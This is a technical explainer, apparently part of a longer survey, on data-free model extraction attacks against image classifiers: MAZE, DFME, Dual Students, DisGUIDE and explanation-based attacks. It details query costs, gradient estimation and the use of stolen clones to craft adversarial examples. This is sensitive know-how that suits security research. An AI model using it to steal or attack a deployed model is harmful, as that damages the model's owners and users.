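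The KL divergence does not always limit an attack this much. Kariyappa and colleagues used it for both networks in the attack that reached 89.85% on CIFAR-10, although Truong and colleagues could not reproduce their results. Micaelli and Storkey found that it worked better than two related measures, the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average. They think it helps by keeping the student's probabilities spread out, which makes large disagreements harder for the generator to find. But Binici and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence for their generator. The best measure probably depends on the rest of the design, and Truong and colleagues' result is the most relevant for an attacker because it comes from a black-box attack.

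### Getting logits from probabilities

The $\ell_1$ distance compares logits, but a target that returns soft labels gives only probabilities. Taking logarithms gets most of the way back. From the definition of softmax,

$$\ln p_i = t_i - \ln\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{t_j}$$

The last term is the same for every class of one image, but differs from image to image. Truong and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average of the logarithms:

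$$\hat{t}_i = \ln p_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln p_j = t_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} t_j$$

The recovered logits $\hat{t}_i$ equal the true ones if the true ones average zero. Two invented answers show a case where this holds and one where it doesn't:

| True logits | Probabilities | Logarithms | After subtracting their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.14, −2.14, −4.14 | 2, 0, −2 |
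| 3, 1, −1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.14, −2.14, −4.14 | 2, 0, −2 |

In the second row, every recovered logit is too low by 1. The recovered logits give the same probabilities as the true ones, so no attacker could correct the error from the probabilities alone, and the error doesn't affect the clone's answers.

The second case also seems to be rare. Truong and colleagues checked three common network architectures and found that the true logits averaged within 0.00002 of zero. This is probably because the usual training loss raises the correct class's logit by exactly as much as it lowers the others combined, so the average stays near its starting point. Without the correction, the logarithms were off by 3.9 to 5.0 on average, about as large as the logits themselves.

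When the researchers skipped the correction, the clone had to reproduce an offset that changed with every image and had no bearing on the class. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 73.2%, below the KL result, while on SVHN it fell only from 95.2% to 94.4%. The advantage of the $\ell_1$ distance on CIFAR-10, the harder task, therefore depends on the correction. It also depends on getting the full list of probabilities with enough decimal places, since a probability rounded to zero has no logarithm.

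### Training again on old queries

The constant change during training causes problems for the clone as well as the generator. Neural networks that learn from a changing stream of data tend to get worse at what they learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Binici and colleagues illustrated this with a small example in which a teacher sorted points on a plane into red, green and blue regions, and a student learned from a fresh set of generated points at each stage. The student learned the green region early on but lost it by the third stage, because none of the new points helped to maintain it.

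The design of the game makes such losses likely. Once the clone matches the target on one set of images, the generator moves on to others, and the clone stops training on the first set. Do and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial networks suffer less from this because their discriminator keeps seeing real samples from a fixed distribution.

The remedy in MAZE is the sixth step of the round, *experience replay*. The clone trains on ten batches of stored queries for every five new ones. Since the attacker kept the target's answers, the extra training uses computing time but no queries. Kariyappa and colleagues compared the attack with and without replay and found that replay improved the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average. Replay also keeps the generator from returning to images like those it has already sent. If the clone got worse on earlier images, it would disagree with the target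 there again, and the attacker would spend queries on answers very like those already stored. Replay isn't essential, though, since Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without it.

Some remedies from data-free distillation suit an attacker less well. Binici and colleagues keep a limited bank of old images but run them through the teacher again each time, which costs nothing when the teacher is on one's own computer. Do and colleagues keep a second, slower generator, whose weights $\tilde{\theta}$ are a running average of the main generator's weights $\theta$:

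$$\tilde{\theta}_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\tilde{\theta}_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

$\alpha$ is generally set to 0.95, so at each stage the slower generator closes only a twentieth of the gap between it and the main generator, and it keeps producing older kinds of images. In a related method, *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (2023) trains an extra generative model to imitate the main generator's past output. Both methods save storage by making new images that resemble the old ones, but an attacker would have to pay for the target's answer to each new image.

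Replay reduces the swings in accuracy but does not eliminate them. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) tracked DisGUIDE, a later attack that uses two clones and a store of a million old queries. Its CIFAR-10 clone was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. The researchers measured this accuracy on real test images. An attacker without such images would not know when to stop.

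Nguyen and colleagues try to steady the generator itself. In each round they make a temporary copy of it, train the copy for two steps, and use the copy to produce the queries. They then move the original only part of the way towards the copy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\hat{\theta} - \theta)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the copy's weights, and $\epsilon$ sets how far the original moves. The original is meant to learn what useful images have in common from round to round, while the copy adapts to the clones' current mistakes. With 10 million queries, the final clone reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.82% and 50.21% for DisGUIDE.

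Accuracy also varied less from the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack onwards. In the last quarter it averaged 82.95% (95% confidence interval ±0.35 points), compared with 80.94% (±0.73 points) for DisGUIDE. These intervals are for the average over many checks, so accuracy at a single stopping point could still be considerably lower. Final accuracy also depended on the number of training steps for the copy. It was 81.00% with one step (slightly below DisGUIDE), 85.24% with two, and 83.22% with five. The researchers compared these settings by testing the finished copies on real photographs, which a data-free attacker could not do.

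## How is the generator trained when the target gives no gradients?

Unlike Micaelli and Storkey, an attacker with black-box access has to estimate the generator's gradients from the target's outputs. Kariyappa et al. and Truong et al. did this by sending the target slightly altered copies of each generated image and measuring how much the disagreement changed. The technique is called *zeroth-order gradient estimation* because it uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. Training the generator this way takes many queries, 69% of the total in MAZE.

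### The missing part of the gradient

The generator has weights $\theta_G$ and turns noise $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$. To increase the disagreement loss $L$, the attacker needs to know how $L$ changes as each weight changes. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \times \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

The second factor describes how the image changes with the generator's weights. The attacker owns the generator, so can calculate this factor exactly by backpropagation, the standard method of working out gradients layer by layer. The first factor describes how the disagreement changes with the image, and it depends on both models. Writing $T_i$ and $C_i$ for the target's and clone's outputs for class $i$,

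$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial T_i}\,\nabla_x T_i + \frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\,\nabla_x C_i \right)$$

The attacker can compute everything here except $\nabla_x T_i$, the gradient of the target's output with respect to the image. Training the clone doesn't require this gradient, because the target's output for a given image doesn't depend on the clone's weights, so the attacker can treat it as a constant.

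### Forward differences

Both groups estimate the whole of $\partial L / \partial x$ with the method of *forward differences*. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, moves the image a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and compares the loss before and after:

$$\hat{g}(x; u) = d\,\frac{L(x + \epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, and both groups set $\epsilon$ to 0.001. The fraction is the slope of the loss along $u$. Multiplying it by $u$ gives a vector that points uphill along that direction but contains no information about the slope in other directions.

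The factor $d$ makes the estimate correct on average. For a small step, the slope is $u^\top g$, where $g$ is the true gradient, so the estimate is $d\,u u^\top g$. Averaged over all directions, $u u^\top$ equals the identity matrix divided by $d$, which leaves $g$. A single estimate can still be far off, so the attacker may average over $m$ random directions:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat{g}(x; u_j)$$

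Take an "image" with only two values and the function $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, whose true gradient is (3, 1). Two directions give these estimates:

| Direction $u$ | Slope along $u$ | Slope × 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 5.2 | (3.12, 4.16) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 | 3.6 | (2.88, −2.16) |
| Mean of the two | | | (3, 1) |

The first estimate points 35 degrees away from the true gradient and the second 55 degrees away, but their mean equals the true gradient. This works because the function is linear and the two directions are at right angles, so together they cover the plane. Two directions drawn at random would usually leave some error.

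To cover a CIFAR-10 image in the same way, the attacker would need 3,072 nudged copies as well as the original. One generator update on a batch of 128 images would therefore take 393,344 queries, and a budget of 30 million queries would allow only 76 updates. For this reason, Truong and colleagues rejected a more thorough method from research on adversarial examples.

With only a few directions, the estimate is very poor. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given gradient, typically about 89 degrees away. Averaging over ten directions reduces the angle to about 87 degrees. But a single estimate never points downhill, at least for a small enough step, because its overlap with the true gradient is

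$$g^\top \hat{g} = d\,(u^\top g)^2 \ge 0$$

Each update also combines the estimates for a whole batch of images, and an attack makes thousands of updates, so small steps in roughly the right direction can add up.

### Why the attacker nudges the image

Nudging the generator's weights directly would avoid the chain rule but take more queries, because the number needed for a good estimate grows with the number of values being adjusted, and the generator has millions of weights. After each nudge, the attacker would have to generate a new batch and send it to the target, and the result would be a single slope in a space of millions of dimensions. Nudging the images instead, with the same number of queries, gives a separate slope for every image, each in only 3,072 dimensions. Backpropagation then carries these estimates through the generator to its weights without further queries.

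There is also a practical difficulty with the range of pixel values. The targets accept values from −1 to 1, and a nudge could push a pixel beyond that range. Both generators end with the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range. The attacker therefore nudges the values $a$ that go into this function, rather than the finished image $x = \tanh(a)$:

$$\hat{g}(a; u) = d\,\frac{L(\tanh(a + \epsilon u)) - L(\tanh(a))}{\epsilon}\,u$$

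Every query is then a valid image, however large the nudge.

A nudge with a step of 0.001, spread over 3,072 values, changes a typical value by only about 0.00002. An ordinary image file stores each colour at one of 256 levels, which are about 0.008 apart on this scale. Rounding to those levels would leave most values unchanged and move a few by much more than intended. An attacker who could upload only such files would probably need a larger step, which would make the estimates less accurate.

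The target's answers must also be precise enough to show the effect of a very small change to the input. In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) compared estimated gradients with the target's true gradients and found that the estimates were much worse when the target returned only hard labels, which give just the most likely class. A very small change to the input rarely changes that class.

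### What a round costs

Suppose that each round uses batches of $B$ images, updates the generator $N_G$ times and updates the clone $N_C$ times. A generator update needs the target's answer to each original image and to $m$ nudged copies, while a clone update needs one answer per image. The number of queries in a round is therefore

$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big)$$

In each round, Kariyappa and colleagues used batches of 128, ten directions, one generator update and five clone updates. This takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, of which 1,408 train the generator and 640 train the clone. Their budget of 30 million queries lasts about 14,600 rounds.

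The attack by Truong and colleagues, which they call DFME (data-free model extraction), uses only one direction. With batches of 256 and the same number of updates, a round costs 1,792 queries, and 20 million queries last for about 11,200 rounds. The share of queries that train the clone is

$$r = \frac{N_C}{N_C + (m+1)N_G}$$

which falls from 71% with one direction to 31% with ten. Truong and colleagues recorded how many queries they needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different values of $m$. Multiplying these totals by $r$ gives the number of queries that went to the clone:

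| Directions ($m$) | Clone's share of queries | Queries to reach 85% (millions) | Of which trained the clone (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.04 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 56% | 10.02 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 45% | 16.33 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36% | 13.80 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 31% | 20.00 | 6.3 |

The clone needed roughly 5 to 7 million training images whatever the value of $m$. Better gradient estimates may have made the images slightly more useful, but not by enough to offset the extra queries. The totals don't rise steadily with $m$, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences, and the near tie between one direction and three means little. Truong and colleagues found that, over the whole attack, different values of $m$ performed similarly for a given number of queries.

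### How accurate the clones were

The table gives the main results of both attacks, with accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Target's task | Queries (millions) | Target's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | FashionMNIST | 30 | 91.04 | 82.90 | 0.91 |
| MAZE | SVHN | 30 | 95.25 | 94.32 | 0.99 |
| MAZE | GTSRB | 30 | 97.43 | 88.31 | 0.91 |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 | 92.26 | 89.85 | 0.97 |
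| DFME | SVHN | 2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 0.99 |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 95.5 | 88.1 | 0.92 |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 30 | 95.5 | 89.9 | 0.94 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the most impressive because clones trained on plain noise did no better than guessing. On SVHN, Truong and colleagues reached 84.1% with noise, so the generator added only 11 points. With 30 million queries, the two CIFAR-10 clones were almost equally accurate. MAZE's clone has the higher normalised accuracy only because its target was less accurate.

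Kariyappa and colleagues used the same 22-layer clone architecture against all four targets. The targets were smaller networks of two different designs, so the attack didn't depend on matching the architecture. Truong and colleagues also argue that an attacker needs only general knowledge, such as that convolutional networks suit images. But their clone was a smaller network from the target's family, so their experiments are a weaker test of this claim.

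The number of queries MAZE needed varied widely between tasks. It reached a normalised accuracy of 0.95 with about 5 million queries on SVHN but needed about 30 million on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, it needed 30 million to reach 0.90. The paper's figures for FashionMNIST are inconsistent. One table lists more than 30 million queries to reach 0.90, but the main result is 0.91 with exactly 30 million.

Other researchers have not always matched these accuracies. Nguyen and colleagues got only 59.09% when they ran DFME on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries. They consider such attacks impractical because estimating gradients takes so many queries. But how practical an attack is depends on how the owner supplies the model. Truong and colleagues argue on their project page that the threat is greater for models that run on a user's own device, where an attacker can usually send unlimited queries for free.

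### How good does the estimate have to be?

Kariyappa and colleagues repeated MAZE with the target's true gradients, which a real attacker could not get. To make any difference easier to see, they cut the query budgets to 1.25 million for FashionMNIST and SVHN, 10 million for GTSRB and 20 million for CIFAR-10. The true gradients improved the clone's accuracy by only 3.8% on average. At the full 30 million queries, the difference was negligible. An estimate about 87 degrees away from the true gradient was almost as useful to the attack as the gradient itself. The generator only has to keep moving towards images on which the target and clone disagree more, not find the one on which they disagree most.

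Truong and colleagues tested the opposite extreme by estimating the gradient along one direction and reversing the estimate at random half the time, so that it was as likely to point downhill as uphill. The CIFAR-10 clone never got above 20% accuracy. The reversed estimates had the same length as the normal ones and lay along the same lines, but on average they cancelled out. The generator's training therefore matters, because changing its weights at random varies the images sent to this target but is not enough to copy it.

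### Can an attack work with one direction?

Truong and colleagues used a single direction for their main results, but Kariyappa and colleagues had found that using fewer directions helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Kariyappa's group compared 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions at the same reduced budgets. On FashionMNIST and SVHN, fewer directions gave better clones because more of the budget went to training the clone. On GTSRB, accuracy rose as the number of directions dropped from 20 to 5, but fell with only 1. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 20 directions to 10, but fell with fewer than 10. They concluded that harder tasks need better gradient estimates.

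DFME's success with one direction on CIFAR-10 contradicts this conclusion, at least as a general rule. Several differences between the attacks might explain the conflicting results. For example, MAZE uses the KL divergence as its loss, while DFME uses the $\ell_1$ distance. But when Truong and colleagues ran DFME with the KL divergence and one direction, the clone still reached 76.7% accuracy, so the loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

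The way each group updated the generator is another possible cause. An estimate from $m$ directions is typically about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the true gradient, or 55 times for one direction and 18 times for ten. Kariyappa and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in proportion to the estimate, so a longer, noisier estimate produces a longer, noisier step. Truong and colleagues used Adam, which scales each weight's step using running averages of recent gradients. This should limit the damage from very long estimates and let weak signals build up over many rounds. DFME's larger batches also give each update twice as many images to average over. Neither group reports a test that changed only the optimiser or the batch size, so the cause remains uncertain.

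Truong and colleagues also suggest that precise gradient estimates help little early in an attack, when the clone is still too poor to provide the generator with much useful information. That would favour starting with rough estimates and increasing $m$ as the attack goes on, but they kept $m$ fixed within each run.

### Estimating gradients without a generator

An attacker can also use forward differences to improve each image separately. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) starts from smooth random colour gradients and adjusts each image until the target gives a chosen class a probability of 0.999, using eight random directions for each adjustment.

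To make the estimates more accurate, they varied only 48 values instead of all 3,072 independently. They drew a random 4 × 4 pattern for each colour and enlarged it to the size of the image. Once the chosen class had a probability of 0.5, they switched to 8 × 8 patterns. The clone then trained on distorted versions of the finished images for 200 passes, and each distorted version required another query.

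For a CIFAR-10 target with 95.31% accuracy, 40,000 images took about 36 million queries, or 900 per image, and the distorted versions took another 8 million. The clone reached 87.97% accuracy. DFME had used 20 million queries to reach 88.1% against a similar network. Other targets took far more queries to copy, with about 200 million in all for an older type of network trained on CIFAR-10 and 764 million for a FashionMNIST classifier.

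A shared generator probably saves queries because each update to its weights affects every later image, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had to start again for each one. But the comparison does not isolate this effect. They used images that the target classified confidently rather than images on which it disagreed with the clone. They also checked the clone on real test images after every pass and reported the best result, which a data-free attacker could not do. Making 200,000 images instead of 40,000 raised the clone's accuracy to 91.32%, but producing the images alone took 161 million queries.

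### Services that return explanations

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, showing which parts of the input affected it most. One of the simplest kinds, the *vanilla gradient*, shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the target's output for class $i$. This is $\nabla_x T_i$, which a black-box attacker otherwise has to estimate.

*MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack that inserts these explanations directly into the chain rule. The generator's updates are then the same as they would be for someone who had the target's weights. The attacker no longer needs nudged copies, so a round costs

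$$B\,(N_G + N_C)$$

With one generator update and five clone updates, this uses six-sevenths as many queries as a DFME round with the same batch size, and three-eighths as many as a MAZE round. The calculation assumes that one query returns the gradients for every class, since the disagreement loss depends on all of them.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) give the CIFAR-10 results in *SoK*, a review of attacks that use explanations. The clone reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, whereas DFME needed 20 million to reach the same accuracy when it was rerun for the new attack's paper. Saving one query in seven could not produce an eightfold difference, so most of the benefit must come from having exact gradients. With 20 million queries, the clone reached 91.61%, but that is only about 3.5 points above the 88.1% that Truong and colleagues originally reported for DFME.

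Oksuz and colleagues caution that these budgets are still large, so the result doesn't mean that every service offering gradient explanations can be copied with few queries.

Other research supports the idea that gradients reveal much more than ordinary answers. For a linear model such as $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, one gradient gives all the weights. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a small MNIST network, in which a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label-only queries.

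Other kinds of explanation may give an attacker less information about the target. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of classifiers for tabular data, notes that some numbers in a common type of explanation describe the service's background data rather than its model, so an attacker with similar data could estimate them without the explanation. According to the study, its conclusions may not apply to neural networks or to data-free attacks.

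Services also often modify gradients to make explanations easier to read. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, and Integrated Gradients combines gradients along a path from a blank or neutral image to the real one. Neither gives the exact gradient at the real image. *MEGEX*, a 2022 follow-up by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, extended the attack to Integrated Gradients. According to Oksuz and colleagues, both kinds of explanation helped the attacker on FashionMNIST and SVHN but helped less on CIFAR-10.

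However, modifying explanations may not be a reliable defence. Oksuz and colleagues describe another data-free attack, by Yan and colleagues, that trains the clone to match the target's explanations as well as its predictions. The attack outperformed DFME on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and simple changes to the explanations altered the clone's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

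## Can clones stand in for the target when the generator is trained?

Estimating gradients takes 69% of the queries in MAZE and 29% in DFME. Beetham and colleagues removed this cost by training two clones instead of one. Their attack, Dual Students, trains the generator to increase the difference between the two clones' answers, and leaves the target out of that calculation. The attacker has the weights of both clones, so backpropagation gives exact gradients without any queries. The generator's goal is

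$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert C_1(G(z)) - C_2(G(z)) \rVert_1$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the clones and the double bars stand for the $\ell_1$ distance. Each clone still trains to match the target on the generated images. Both use the same images and the same answers from the target, so the second clone adds computing time but no queries. A round costs $B N_C$ queries, and with five clone updates that is five-sevenths of a DFME round. *DiMEx* lists Dual Students as computationally expensive and slow to start.

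### What disagreement guarantees

The argument for using a second clone rests on the triangle inequality, which holds for every image $x$:

$$\lVert C_1(x) - C_2(x) \rVert_1 \;\le\; \lVert C_1(x) - T(x) \rVert_1 + \lVert C_2(x) - T(x) \rVert_1$$

The left side is the distance between the clones, which the attacker can calculate for free. The right side is the clones' combined error, which is what the attacker would like the generator to increase. Here are two invented cases in which the target gives an image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1):

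| Clone 1 | Clone 2 | Distance between clones | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |

In the first case, the clones are 0.8 apart, so at least one of them must be 0.4 or more from the target, whatever the target's answer. The attacker therefore knows before querying the target that at least one clone can learn from the answer. In the second case, both clones are badly wrong in the same way, so the generator gets no reward for the image.

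A large disagreement between the clones guarantees a large error, but the error can also be large when the disagreement is small. Beetham and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that increasing the disagreement ensures that one of the clones is getting further from the target. If the generator moved from the second image to the first, the disagreement would rise from 0 to 0.8 while the combined error fell from 2.0 to 1.2.

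### Mistakes that both clones make

How much this matters depends on how often two clones make the same mistake. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, varying only the starting weights or the order of the images. If each network mislabels a share $\epsilon$ of the test images, the share on which the pair disagrees could range from 0, if their mistakes are identical, to $2\epsilon$, if they never get the same image wrong. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the error $\epsilon$ was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

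If two networks each mislabel 10% of images and disagree on 10%, they can give the same wrong answer on at most 5% of images, which is half of each network's mistakes. At the other end of the range, the limit is about 60% of each network's mistakes. If clones behave similarly, a generator trained to find images on which they disagree could miss around half of a clone's mistakes at any given point in training.

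But these networks classified real photographs, and a generator's images look nothing like them. Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the match between error and disagreement depends on calibration, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In their experiments, calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, and good calibration did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar data. A two-clone attack is designed to produce unfamiliar images with high disagreement, so the share of mistakes that the clones have in common could be quite different on those images.

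The attack has some protection against mistakes the clones share, because the attacker sends every generated image to the target, including those on which the clones agree. Such a mistake gets corrected if the generator happens to produce an image that reveals it. The worst case is a pair of clones that agree everywhere, because the generator then has no gradient to follow. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, acknowledge that their two clones could in theory agree completely on wrong answers. This never happened in their experiments, and they suggest starting again if it does.

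A later test of DisGUIDE may show such a failure. In *CaBaGE*, Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran it with only 25,000 hard-label queries against a simple MNIST network with no convolutional layers. The clones had 11.35% accuracy in all three runs. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so clones that answered "1" to everything would score exactly that. Training more often on stored queries did not help, but drawing those queries equally from every class raised accuracy to 48.58%. Class imbalance was therefore at least part of the problem, and disagreement between the clones was not enough for the generator to correct it.

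### Are the gradients any better?

Beetham and colleagues compared the two-clone gradient and DFME's forward-difference estimate with the target's true gradient, after scaling them all to the same length. The two-clone gradient was closer to the true one on both generated images and real CIFAR-10 photographs, whether the labels were soft or hard.

This standard is easy to meet, since an estimate from one random direction is typically about 89 degrees away from the true gradient. DFME's errors are random and tend to cancel out over many updates, whereas the two-clone gradient is an exact gradient of the wrong quantity, so more updates won't average out a mistake that the clones share. Kariyappa and colleagues had also found that exact gradients improved their clones by only a few per cent, so more precise gradients are unlikely to explain a large gain in accuracy.

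### How accurate the clones were

The table compares Dual Students with DFME, which Beetham and colleagues ran on the same targets. The budget was 20 million queries for the two CIFAR tasks and 2 million for the others. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Target's task | Target | DFME, soft labels | Dual Students, soft labels | Dual Students, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66 | 99.15 | 99.36 | 99.25 |
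| FashionMNIST | 93.84 | 85.17 | 91.17 | 80.53 |
| GTSRB | 97.21 | 96.35 | 96.40 | 93.20 |
| SVHN | 96.20 | 95.33 | 95.72 | 95.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 88.10 | 91.34 | 78.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99 | 26.46 | 45.32 | 9.77 |

The generator's training no longer depends on small changes in the target's probabilities, so the attack can work with hard labels, although methods built for hard labels do better on CIFAR-100. In another hard-label test, on CIFAR-10, the clones reached 74.95% even though the attacker didn't know how many classes there were and added an output to the clones whenever the target returned a new label.

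Part of the gain may come from averaging the two clones' answers rather than from the generator. The reported accuracy is for that average, which is usually more accurate than a single network's answer, and DFME had only one clone.

The number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10 helps to separate the effects. The middle column below shows what DFME would have needed if it had saved the queries it used on gradients and changed nothing else:

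| Accuracy reached | DFME (millions) | Five-sevenths of DFME (millions) | Dual Students (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 | 3.49 | 3.57 |
| 80% | 7.02 | 5.01 | 5.54 |
| 85% | 11.56 | 8.26 | 6.43 |

Up to 80% accuracy, adding the second clone saved no more queries than dropping the nudged copies would have. Dual Students saved more only beyond that point, perhaps because the clones had by then become a better guide to the target, or because of the averaging.

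Accuracy also depended on the number of clone updates per generator update. It was about 91% with four to six, 66.59% with one, and 76.05% with ten.

On CIFAR-100, the generator produced some classes far more often than others. The same classes were hard to generate in repeated runs, so Beetham and colleagues suggest adding a term that rewards balance between classes.

### Fooling the target with a clone

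Beetham and colleagues also used their soft-label clones to make adversarial examples against the CIFAR-10 target, changing each pixel by at most 3/255 of its range. They tried FGSM, which takes one step along the gradient, and PGD, which takes many small steps. In a targeted attack, the example must make the target choose a particular wrong class. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model used to craft the examples | One step | Many steps | Many steps, targeted |
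|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 45.00 | 96.78 | 76.32 |
| A model trained on the target's real data | 33.12 | 55.01 | 28.33 |
| DFME clone | 56.84 | 83.59 | 51.97 |
| Dual Students clone | 62.35 | 91.04 | 61.96 |

A stolen clone was much more useful for this purpose than a separate model trained on the real photographs. Beetham and colleagues attribute this to the clones having learned from millions of the target's answers, which brought their gradients closer to the target's. The result fits Micaelli and Storkey's finding that students trained on generated images match their teacher's decision boundaries unusually well.

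More surprisingly, the clones' gradients worked better than the target's own in the one-step attack. Beetham and colleagues suspect that the target's gradients are noisier, and noise disrupts a single large step more easily. With many small steps, the target's gradients worked best, as one would expect.

Hard labels lowered the success rate of the many-step attack using the Dual Students clone from 91.04% to 62.21%, which was still higher than the rate for the model trained on real data.

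### DisGUIDE and the class diversity loss

DisGUIDE has the term for class balance that Dual Students lacked, and it also uses experience replay. Its generator minimises

$$L_G = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{ik} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k \ln \omega_k$$

for a batch of $N$ images and $K$ classes. In the first term, $s_{ik}$ is the standard deviation of the two clones' probabilities for class $k$ on image $i$. With only two clones, this is proportional to the gap between their probabilities, so the term is essentially the $\ell_1$ distance again. The standard deviation has the advantage that it also works for three or more clones.

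The second sum is the *class diversity loss*, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each $\omega_k$ is the average probability that the clones give class $k$ across the batch:

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(C_{1,k}(x_i) + C_{2,k}(x_i)\big)$$

If the clones confidently put every image in one class, the loss is 0. If they spread the batch evenly over ten classes, the loss reaches its minimum of $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.30. With 100 classes, the minimum is about −4.61. Rosenthal and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ from 0.2 for CIFAR-10 to 0.04 for CIFAR-100.

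The loss measures balance by the clones' answers, because using the target's would require queries and provide no gradients. Early in an attack, the clones' answers carry little information about the target's classes. The loss also reaches its minimum if the clones give all ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image, since the averages are then balanced even though no image clearly belongs to any class. The disagreement term discourages this, because two clones with identical probabilities don't disagree.

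In each round, DisGUIDE updates the generator once and trains the clones on one batch of 256 new queries, followed by three batches drawn from up to a million stored ones. A round therefore uses 256 queries, compared with 1,792 for DFME. Dual Students did badly with one clone update per generator update, but replay gives DisGUIDE four, which may be why it needs so few new images.

Rosenthal and colleagues repeated the main experiments five times and give 95% confidence intervals:

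| Target's task | Answers | Queries (millions) | Target's accuracy (%) | Clones' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels | 20 | 95.54 | 94.02 ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 8 | 95.54 | 87.93 ± 1.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft labels | 10 | 77.52 | 69.47 ± 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard labels | 10 | 77.70 | 62.04 ± 1.03 |

In the last row, the clones had the same architecture as the target. When the target was a larger network, their accuracy was 58.72%.

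With soft labels, DisGUIDE needed an average of 3.13 million queries to match the 88.1% accuracy that DFME had reached on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. Eliminating the gradient queries would have reduced DFME's total only to about 14 million, so most of the reduction came from other changes. Replay, the diversity loss, a different learning-rate schedule and averaging two clones may all have contributed.

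A smaller change was to turn an eighth of the generated images grey, following an earlier finding that this improved the spread of classes. It hardly affected the soft-label result. With hard labels, average accuracy rose from 85.54% to 87.93%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

DisGUIDE's gain over Dual Students was largest on CIFAR-100, where soft-label accuracy rose from 45.32% to 69.47% with half the queries. This suggests that class balance matters more when there are more classes, although Dual Students also lacked replay. CaBaGE keeps DisGUIDE's generator loss but uses eight generators and balances classes more strictly in both new and stored queries. Its clones reached 75.96% on CIFAR-100 with the same 10 million soft-label queries, within two points of the target's accuracy.

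### Generators that cooperate with a single clone

A single clone can also replace the target in the generator's training if the generator stops looking for disagreement. Hong, Huang and Chen (2022), in *MEGA*, trained the generator to produce images that the clone classifies confidently:

$$L_G = -\ln \max_k C_k(G(z))$$

One method uses the clone's confidence to guide the generator, on the reasoning that a good classifier is usually confident about real images, so confidence should lead the generator towards useful ones. The attacker draws one set of noise vectors and reuses it in every round. In each round, the generator turns the vectors into images, the target labels the images, and the clone trains on them repeatedly until its loss stops falling. The generator then trains to raise the clone's confidence, so the same noise produces new images in the next round.

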